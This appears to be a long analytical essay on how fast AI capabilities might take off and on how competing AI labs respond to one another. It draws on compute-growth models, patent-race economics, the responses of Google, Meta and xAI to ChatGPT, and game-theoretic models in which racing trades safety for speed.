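The best-known argument for a sudden jump is that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build rockets. If AI crosses a similar threshold, the last version before the jump might earn very little. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, is the main defender of this view. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers select AI systems for usefulness at every stage. A jump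 could also come from a new algorithm vastly better than the old ones at some essential step. Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of this kind, but has not found an equally strong reason to expect one in AI.

If AI improves gradually, sales from each step finance the next and use up the overhang. Before a sudden jump, investors would have little reason to spend, and whoever made the breakthrough could then buy or rent a large stock of idle or poorly used chips. In Davidson's model, takeoffs of less than a year mostly depend on a small gap combined with plenty of room to increase the largest training run's share of chips.

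Revenue offers a rough test of whether takeoff will include a sudden jump. Suppose a jump could come at any point while AI's annual revenue grew from $10 million to $10 trillion, and was equally likely during each tenfold increase. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn more than $100 billion a year, so four of the six increases have passed without a jump. Someone who began with Christiano's one-in-three chance of a jump should lower it to about one in seven. Defenders of a jump answer that they expect it from a different kind of system, so their view implies nothing about how much today's chatbots earn. That position is consistent, but it means that AI revenue cannot count as evidence against them until it is large enough to transform the economy by itself.

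### Problems with the wake-up, and a later update

A critic of Davidson's model found that changing the size of the gap can move the wake-up date, which makes little sense. The code starts from the computation needed for 100 percent automation and works downwards, spacing the lower thresholds further apart when the gap is larger. AI that can do 5 percent of tasks needs about 1/27 of the effective compute needed for 20 percent if the gap is 10,000, but about 1/316 if the gap is 10 million.

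If a user decides the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more effective compute than Davidson thought, but keeps the requirement for 20 percent automation the same, the model lowers the requirement for the easiest tasks, and investors wake up about two and a half years sooner. The critic changed the formula so that a harder final stage no longer affected the early ones. With that change, the wake-up date stayed the same and the takeoff in this example lengthened from 8.6 to 11 years.

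The critic also questioned Davidson's claim that, for AI of a given difficulty, a slower takeoff means an earlier arrival. The same cause could make takeoff slow and full automation late. For example, AI might automate easy tasks quickly and then run short of good data for the harder ones. Investors might cut their spending, as they did in the AI winters. The model doesn't include such a cut, because it assumes that investors stay interested once they recognize AI's potential.

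Investors have also responded earlier than the model assumed. The largest technology companies greatly increased their spending while AI revenue was still far below $3 trillion a year. The comparison is imperfect because the $3 trillion refers to the value AI could readily add each year, not its revenue. But if investors respond to the revenue they expect from AI, the money arrives sooner and less of the overhang is left for takeoff.

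A later rerun of the model replaced Davidson's estimate that effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year with more recent measurements of about 12-fold. It also assumed that the best AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. In the original central scenario, full automation came in 2040. The new measurements alone moved that date to late 2034, the automation assumption alone to 2032, and the two together to late 2028. The mean across cautious, central and aggressive scenarios was about 2030.

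Growth of 12-fold a year would cross a 10,000-fold gap in 3.7 years even without help from AI. The measured growth rate is better evidence than the 2.5 percent figure, which the rerun's author called hard to ground in data. The rerun assumed that growth in computation would slow from 2025, because keeping up the recent pace beyond about 2030 would cost each leading lab hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2030 estimate therefore doesn't depend on investors funding that pace indefinitely.

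### Whether AI research makes money matter less

If AI can do enough of the research, progress might speed up without any further increase in funding. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*: progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of training computation stay constant. In their simplest model it happens if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

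Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. They put the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, and the third at about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests, so each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

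Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models to see how close AI is to the 15 percent threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is well below the threshold. The researchers think the engineers probably overestimated their gain.

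Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in an August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. A gain of less than twofold over 16 points would be at most 4.4 percent a point.

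Measures of individual tasks give much larger numbers. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people now struggle to review all the code Claude produces. If writing code takes half of a project's time, an AI that writes it instantly only doubles the project's speed.

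Below the threshold, AI's contribution makes money more effective. If k is the product of the three terms, then in the model each extra percentage point of growth in outside research inputs eventually adds 1 ÷ (1 − k) points to the growth of algorithms. A gain of 4.4 percent per index point gives a k of about 0.29 and a multiplier of 1.4, while a gain of 9 percent gives a k of about 0.59 and a multiplier of 2.4. Progress would keep accelerating without further growth in funding only if k passed 1. The multiplier effect takes time to build up, so only part of it would occur during a short takeoff.

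AI also removes one obstacle to turning money into progress. A lab that wanted more research once had to find and train more people, but it can now run more copies of a model. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Labs can now use computation for some of the work they once had to hire people to do, though the 100-fold growth does not imply an equal gain in research.

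The extra researchers still need computation for their experiments, and some of their ideas may work only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an extreme case in which capability equals training computation multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training computation. With 1,000 units of each, capability is 1,000,000. If AI doubles algorithmic quality, capability does not change until the lab also buys more computation.

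AI may also improve only some parts of the work. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half of the computation. If AI nearly eliminates the computation needed for one of them, the total falls by almost half, and further improvements to that step save little more. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce spurts of growth that fade until AI starts to improve the other step. In August 2025, METR published forecasts of whether growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, gave it 8 percent.

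These calculations leave out the extra income that better AI brings a lab, which can pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this by adding two terms to k, one for the extra chips' effect on training and one for their effect on research. Suppose each extra index point increased a lab's budget by 5 percent. Multiplying that by 6.5 adds 0.33 through larger training runs. If computation makes up two-thirds of research costs, more experiments and more AI researchers add another 0.22. The total is 0.83 with the lower estimate of k and 1.13 with the higher one, and only the higher total is enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

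The 5 percent figure is invented. Cunningham and colleagues list how much more a lab can raise from investors when its model improves among the numbers that are still missing. They expect the financial loop to work more slowly than the research loop, because it depends on building and powering chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* lists shortages of energy and chips among the possible causes of a stall, though Anthropic considers a stall unlikely. Some obstacles are political. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

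## How rivals respond when one firm is ahead

When one lab reaches a milestone, its rivals can spend more to catch up, or conclude that they have lost and stop. Economists have modelled this choice since the 1970s, mostly as a race for a patent, in which the first firm to make a discovery takes the whole prize. The rivals' choice depends on when firms pay for their research, how well they can see each other's progress, and whether a follower can still overtake the leader.

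### Races in which past work doesn't count

In the simplest patent race, each firm's spending buys it a hazard rate of success. The race is memoryless, so a firm that has searched for three years without success is no closer to the discovery than one that started this morning. Two formulas follow:

chance that a firm wins = its own rate ÷ the sum of all the rates

expected time to the discovery = 1 ÷ the sum of all the rates

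A single firm that succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year takes five years on average. With two such firms, the first success takes 2.5 years on average, and each firm has an even chance of winning. If one of them raises its rate to 0.3, the expected time falls to 2 years and that firm's chance of winning rises to 60 percent.

Whether a firm works harder when it gains a rival depends on when it pays for its research. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays for its research programme at the start. Another rival lowers the firm's chance of getting that money back, so it invests less. In a 1980 model by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde, firms pay as they go until one wins, and another rival makes each firm spend faster. More rivals make an undecided race worth less to each firm, so it gains more by winning sooner.

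The table covers both models, assuming that firms discount the future at 10 percent a year and that their research costs rise with the square of the rate. In each model, the prize is just large enough that two firms would each choose a rate of 0.2.

| | Paying at the start (Loury) | Paying as they go (Lee and Wilde) |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's rate with two firms | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Each firm's rate with three firms | 0.18 | 0.22 |
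| Expected time to discovery with three firms | 1.8 years | 1.5 years |
| One firm's best reply if its only rival moves to 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Adding a third firm makes the discovery happen sooner in both cases, because that firm contributes more than the others cut back. Firms respond only slightly to a faster rival, and their responses go in opposite directions.

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, warns against reading too much into the contrast, because a firm that spends more each year in a shorter race may spend less in total. In the example, each firm in Lee and Wilde's model expects to spend about a quarter less over the whole race when there are three firms than when there are two. Vickers also combined ongoing costs and costs committed in advance in one model, and could not say in general whether an extra rival would increase or reduce research. AI labs have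 both kinds of cost, since they pay researchers month by month but sign contracts for computing power years ahead.

Past work doesn't count in these models, so no firm can ever be ahead. The models can still describe how a lab responds to a new or faster competitor.

### When a follower gives up

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race between two firms that research at the same fixed speed. A firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has already spent on research. The prize is large enough for one firm to expect a profit if it researches alone, but both firms would expect a loss if both stayed to the end.

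In a model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm that starts one day before its rival wins the market without a contest. It always has one more day of experience, so it is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever the other firm does. After that it will never quit, so the follower would lose money by staying in. The follower can work this out in advance, so it never starts, even though its chance of making the discovery would have been almost as good as the leader's. They call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

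The follower has a reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog the leader. It might do so by luck. If the research has two stages, the follower may finish the first before the leader does, and then the leader has to consider quitting. The follower can also leapfrog by moving before the leader notices. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and in each period a firm can take one step at a cost of 8 or two steps at a cost of 20. The leader has two steps left and the follower has three, and neither sees the other's choice until the period ends.

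The follower would take two steps and draw level if it expected the leader to take one, and would quit if it expected the leader to take two. But if the follower were going to quit, the leader could save money by going slowly. So in equilibrium both firms act unpredictably. The leader takes two steps a third of the time, and the follower quits 94 percent of the time. Drawing level is worth 30 to the follower, and taking two steps gives it a two-thirds chance of drawing level. Its expected gain is therefore 20, exactly what the two steps cost.

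In this model, a follower two or more steps behind always quits. If firms learn of each other's moves sooner, a smaller lead is enough to make the follower quit. AI labs can test their rivals' released systems but usually know little about those still in training, so a lab that seems too far behind to win may still have reason to continue.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, modelled a race in which two players take turns to move. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Who is ahead, and who wins, depends on each player's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it turns money into progress. A firm that is further from the finish but values the prize much more can make its rival give up.

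### How a lead changes everyone's effort

Followers in these models either compete or quit. In later models they can also slow down, which economists call the *discouragement effect*. Vickers calculated the efforts of two firms in a three-stage race, where a firm's effort is its hazard rate of finishing the current stage. The table gives effort on a scale where the prize is worth 1. The chances of winning follow from those efforts.

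| Stages left for the leader and the follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 (level) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 77% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% |
| 2 and 2 (level) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 50% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1 and 1 (level) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |

In this model, a milestone slows progress if it opens a gap between the firms and speeds it up if it closes one. When one firm completes the first stage, the follower cuts its effort by 36 percent and the leader raises its own by only 3 percent. Their combined effort falls by a sixth, so the next success takes about 20 percent longer. If the follower catches up when the leader has one stage left, their combined effort more than doubles.

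*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds the same pattern in its main model, where the leader works harder than the follower and both work harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) also finds it in a race with two stages. None of these models includes danger from the technology itself, but *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds it.

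Rivals' responses also depend on how fiercely firms compete on price. Suppose a firm that is a step ahead earns 10 and the firm behind it earns nothing. If price competition between level firms is so fierce that neither earns anything, pulling ahead is worth 10, but a laggard gains nothing by drawing level. If level firms compete gently and earn 4 each, pulling ahead is worth only 6, while catching up is worth 4. Fierce competition therefore encourages level firms to pull ahead but discourages laggards from catching up.

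*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) builds a model on this difference and tests it on data from British companies. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The model also implies that fiercer competition widens the average gap between leaders and followers. Applied to AI, it suggests that the labs closest to the front will work hardest to get ahead, while price cuts on AI models will give a distant lab less reason to catch up.

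### What followers did after ChatGPT

Google was the most prominent follower when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, though it was hardly behind in research. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT relies on, in 2017, and it had built a chatbot, LaMDA, that it had not opened to the general public. In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and were moving teams onto AI products. Google announced its Bard chatbot in February 2023. In April it merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

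Google first responded to ChatGPT by reassigning existing staff. Its parent company, Alphabet, announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, and its capital spending barely changed that year, at about $32 billion. Capital spending then rose to about $53 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025. Forecasts based only on spending in the first year after ChatGPT's release would have missed most of the response.

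Economic theory gives an established firm reasons both to delay and to hurry. Vickers discusses a model by Jennifer Reinganum in which the incumbent does less research than each of its challengers, since a new invention would partly replace profits it already earns. In another model he discusses, by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, the incumbent outbids its challengers because it would lose more from a rival's entry than the rival would gain. For example, if a monopolist earns 100 and two competing firms would earn 30 each, the monopolist loses 70 when a rival enters, and the rival gains 30. Google's caution before ChatGPT fits Reinganum's model, and its hurry afterwards fits Gilbert and Newbery's. Google may have changed course because ChatGPT made the threat to its search business look real.

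The roles reversed three years later. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which outscored OpenAI's models on many tests. OpenAI responded as Google had, by shifting effort to the area where it was losing ground. Within weeks, according to press reports, Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI and postponed work on advertising and other products so that staff could improve ChatGPT.

xAI's founding is harder to reconcile with preemption. Elon Musk incorporated the company in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. xAI had no AI models, no customers and far less experience than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. In the simplest model of Fudenberg and colleagues, such a firm should have stayed out. Instead, xAI released its first chatbot, Grok, in November 2023, raised $6 billion in May 2024, and then built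 one of the world's largest AI data centres.

Meta had visibly fallen behind by mid-2025. Its Llama 4 models, released that April, had disappointed many developers. In June it responded by agreeing to pay about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It offered some researchers at other labs pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. In October it cut about 600 jobs elsewhere in its AI division while continuing to hire for the core team. Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025.

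Some smaller firms left the race. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build models that could compete with OpenAI's. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling services to businesses. A few months later, the founders of Character.AI went to Google, and the company stopped building its own large models. Both companies still had users and some money, but keeping up would have required much more capital, and neither had a large existing business to help pay for it.

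Large followers therefore mostly spent more, while some small ones dropped out. These are only a few prominent cases, and they can't show what Google or Meta would have spent if no rival had pulled ahead. Even so, they are strong evidence against the idea that a small lead in AI is enough to drive out all rivals.

### Why discouragement may be weaker in AI

Followers, like investors, may conclude from a milestone that the prize is bigger or closer than they thought. In Vickers's three-stage race, every firm's effort is proportional to the value of the prize. A follower one stage behind works 36 percent less than it did when the firms were level, so it would return to its old effort if the milestone raised its estimate of the prize's value by 57 percent. ChatGPT may well have raised Google's and Meta's estimates by more than that. If so, both companies could have spent more than before even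 if OpenAI's lead discouraged them.

Unlike firms in a patent race, which compete for a single prize, AI labs can earn money from each good model. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, studied races with a prize at each stage as well as at the end, and found that even a large lead does not fully discourage the player behind. Suppose a follower has a 10 percent chance of winning a final prize of 100, and the next stage costs 15. With no other reward it should quit, since its expected gain is only 10. If it also has a 40 percent chance of earning 20 from its next model, its expected gain rises to 18 and it should stay. A lab that will never build the best model can still sell a cheaper one or one that is better at a particular job.

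Vickers studied firms that compete for a series of cost-saving patents, and found that whether the leader stays ahead depends on how the firms compete for customers. If they compete fiercely on price, the firm with lower costs always wins the next patent and becomes more dominant. If each firm chooses how much to produce and lets the market set the price, the firm with higher costs may gain more from the next patent and overtake its rival.

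For example, suppose the most any customer would pay is 100 more than the leader's unit cost. If the follower's cost is 10 above the leader's, and the next patent would cut the winner's cost to 10 below the leader's current cost, the follower has more to gain. If the follower's cost is 20 above and the patent would cut the winner's cost to 15 below, the leader has more to gain. AI labs cut prices often, which favours the leader. But a lab that is short of chips can't serve the whole market however low its price, so competition may stay mild enough for followers to keep overtaking. The record of how often the lead has changed, which a later section examines, is a better test than the theory.

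A firm that falls behind is also less likely to give up if it has a wealthy owner, though money alone doesn't make it sensible to stay in a losing race. In Fudenberg and colleagues' example, the follower quits because it expects a loss, and a rich firm should do the same. But Google and Meta also have advertising businesses to protect. Vickers calls a contest *asymmetrical* when one side mainly wants to stop the other from winning, and he finds that this gives the defender an advantage. The challenger may give up even when it is closer to the finish and more efficient. Google doesn't need the best model if a nearly equal one keeps people using its search engine.

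Founders also hold a majority of the votes at both Meta and Alphabet, so outside shareholders can't force either company to stop. A leading firm may have to wait a long time for such rivals to quit. If the prize is too small for two firms and neither gives up, both will lose money. The fall in the biggest technology companies' free cash flow is consistent with that outcome, but at this stage we would see the same fall if the investments were going to pay off.

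## Race models in which speed raises the risk of disaster

An AI lab that hurries may waste money, like a firm in a patent race, but it may also skip tests that would have shown its system to be dangerous, and the harm would extend beyond the lab. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race with this risk.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

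score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

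µ measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 2, differences in capability alone can put one team 2 points ahead of another. If µ is 0.1, they can add at most 0.1, so a team with no precautions beats any fully careful one.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium for three cases. In the no-information case, teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, so they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s to it instead of s(1 − e), a gain of se. But it would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. Cutting safety stops paying when

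se ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, or s = µ ÷ (en)

If µ is larger than en, s stays at its maximum of 1. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the formula gives s = 1, so both teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is 0.

In the private-information case, each team knows only its own capability. The same reasoning gives a team with capability x a safety level of

s(x) = x ÷ (en − e + 1)

again up to 1. Weak teams take more risks because they rarely win, so they have little to lose by being reckless. In the example, s is half of x. The stronger team always wins, and its capability is 4/3 on average, so its average safety is 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33 percent. When µ is no larger than en − e + 1, the general formula is

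risk = 1 − (n × µ) ÷ [(n + 1) × (en − e + 1)]

In the public-information case, every team knows every capability. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it loses, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore not worth the risk as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses

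s = Δ ÷ e

up to 1. A large lead permits caution, and a small one rules it out. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.25 ahead runs a 75 percent risk of disaster, and one that is 0.75 ahead runs a 25 percent risk. A leader that is at least 1 ahead can take full precautions, which happens in a quarter of races when n = 2 and µ = 2. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42 percent.

The formulas give these risks of disaster in other cases.

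| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Capability range (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In all of these cases, risk is lowest when teams have no information. Public information is riskier than private information for some parameter values, but it can be safer when enmity and µ are both low. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but under private information it lowers the risk when µ is large. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win.

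Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 were close to the no-information case, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A public milestone reduces that ignorance. In the first row of the table, this raises the average risk from 0 to 42 percent, but the risk from a particular milestone depends on the gap it reveals between teams. The risk stays at 0 if the leader is far ahead of everyone else, and disaster is almost certain if two teams are level.

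### Adding money to the model

In the model, a team can't buy capability, the race is over in one move, and nobody learns from a rival's progress or an earlier accident. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms and treats capability as the result of talent, money and other resources. With that change, a milestone's effect on safety depends on which firms get the funding it attracts.

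Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5, the follower has 0.9, and e is 1. The lead is 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If investors give the leader enough money to add 0.2 to its capability, the risk falls to 20 percent. If they give the same amount to the follower, the risk rises to 60 percent, and if they fund both equally, it stays at 40 percent. Google and Meta spent heavily after ChatGPT's release, which in this model would have made the race more dangerous by closing the gap.

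The example assumes that money adds only to speed, but a lab can also spend it on safety. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, models each side as dividing its resources between performance and safety. The model behind the example also measures leads in capability rather than time, so it can't convert a lead of 0.6 into months or show how much sooner AI arrives when teams cut corners.

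### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), a working paper from November, models competing labs month by month through takeoff. It defines takeoff as the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, a narrower span than Davidson's. In the model, each lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's potential gains.

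In one model, three racing labs each put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research. Takeoff lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their combined payoff, the share falls to 0.06 percent, takeoff lasts 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 6 percent.

Racing labs go so much faster for two reasons, which Gan calls the contest and the hazard externality. The *contest* is the competition for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level. The *hazard externality* is that a lab's speed endangers all three labs, but the lab counts only its own third of the loss.

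Together these determine how much the danger must fall for a lab to accept another month of delay. Arriving a month earlier raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.75 percent, of which 0.25 percent comes from receiving its money sooner and 2.5 percent from better odds of winning the prize. Since the lab counts only a third of the danger, it accepts the delay only if the total danger falls by three times as much, or 8.25 percent. Under the common rule, all the danger counts and the prize does not, since some lab will win it anyway, so a cut of only 0.25 percent is enough to justify a month of delay.

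| Situation | Hazard cut required for a month's delay | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but no hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality, but no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

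Removing the contest alone lowers the probability by 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate racing from the common rule. Removing the contest after the hazard externality has been removed lowers it by only 27 points. Gan averages the two reductions and attributes about 65 percent of the gap to the contest. Neither force alone would make labs race at close to full speed, because the hazard externality triples the weight of every private reason to hurry.

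### Why halving research barely delays arrival

In Gan's model, a lab that halves the share of its computing power used for research, from 50 to 25 percent, takes 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is this small for two reasons. First, research has diminishing returns. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace, so halving it lowers the pace by 29 percent, which alone would make takeoff 41 percent longer. Second, computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. A slower lab therefore has more of it at each later stage, which reduces the delay to 23 percent.

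The formula for the length of takeoff, T, at a research share x is

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50% ÷ x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

When x is 25 percent, the right side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828, or 3.59, so T is 22.1 months. By the same formula, takeoff would shorten only from 18 to 14.4 months if a milestone brought in enough money to double every lab's computing power at the start of takeoff, without changing how fast that power grew afterward.

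A shorter takeoff can also encourage labs to race harder. Suppose a month's head start is worth as much as before. If takeoff would last 12 months at a 50 percent research share, labs increase their research and finish in 9.4 months. If it would last 36 months at that share, they cut their research and finish in 39 months.

### More labs, or shared findings

In the model, when there are two labs, each puts 11 percent of its computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five labs, each puts in the model's maximum of 95 percent, which leaves nothing for customers, and the probability is 81 percent. An extra lab reduces the share of the danger that each lab takes into account and adds another rival to win the prize from.

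These results assume that adding a lab doesn't itself add danger, so four labs at a given speed are as dangerous as three. If each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may do less research as their number grows, but Gan found that total risk still rose with each added lab, from one to five.

Open source has the opposite effect in its ideal form, in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. No lab can get ahead, so the contest disappears. The hazard externality also disappears, because all the labs share one frontier and each lab's research affects the danger and the arrival date for everyone in the same proportion. Labs that choose their own pace then slow to the pace of the common rule.

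Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of ideal open source: they come after a delay that gives the publisher a head start, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish. Any of these could bring back a reason to race. The result is also consistent with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information raises risk. In that model, a team learns that a rival is close behind but gains nothing it can use, whereas in ideal open source it gains the rival's methods.

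A single lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less. If one of the three slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. More safety research doesn't remove the pressure either. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. If the audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs would also raise capability research to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent.

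### Where these numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions. Gan took them, along with the number of labs and the effect of safety regulation, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and describes them as scenario targets, not estimates. The value of a head start is also an assumption, which Gan chose so that racing labs would put 50 percent of their computing power into research. The model can therefore calculate how far a common rule would slow such labs, but it can't show that real labs would race through takeoff in 18 months.

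Slowing down helps in this model because labs learn about safety in the meantime. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. If labs learned nothing, delay would only expose everyone to dangerous models for longer, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down. Someone who thinks safety research achieves little until the most advanced models exist has reason to doubt the 69-month figure.

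For some inputs, no value of a head start makes labs in the model settle on a 50 percent research share. This happens if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, if a year's pause for safety research would still leave a risk above about 49 percent, or if more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from using advanced models rather than training new ones.

The model's most important failure occurs when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. Labs would then put more than half of their computing power into research even without a contest, because removing a third of such a small danger is not worth a delay. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent, but expects the probability to be higher for a takeoff at full speed. At 25 percent, the model still fits, but the average share of the gap it attributes to the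 contest falls from 65 to 44 percent.

### More firms and more money per firm

In Gan's model, each lab keeps its own computing power when another enters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models a fixed pool of resources divided among firms. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety, so AI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

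They also find that above a critical number of firms, all keep racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive work, even though each expects to be worse off once AGI arrives. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. An executive could therefore sincerely warn about AI while investing billions in it.

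*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that even an enormous loss from a catastrophe deters nobody, because the loss enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out when each decides when to deploy its AI. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan, danger does restrain teams somewhat, because each can reduce it by being more careful or going more slowly. How much the fear of disaster restrains a lab therefore depends on whether the lab thinks its choices affect the outcome, and a lab with many rivals may think they have little effect.

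In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more money always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra money can lower the risk of disaster because firms spend some of it on safety, but above a critical number of firms it raises the risk. A milestone that attracts both money and new firms, such as ChatGPT, which drew in Musk's xAI, could therefore make the race more dangerous when the money alone would have made it safer. The critical number depends on quantities that nobody has measured, such as the value of being first, so the model can't show whether today's handful of frontier labs is above or below it.

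The models differ on whether one firm can slow the others by promising to be careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. In Gan's baseline, rivals don't respond when one lab slows down slightly, and if the prize were smaller, they would respond by speeding up.

### Races played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people compete in an online race. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

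A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk.

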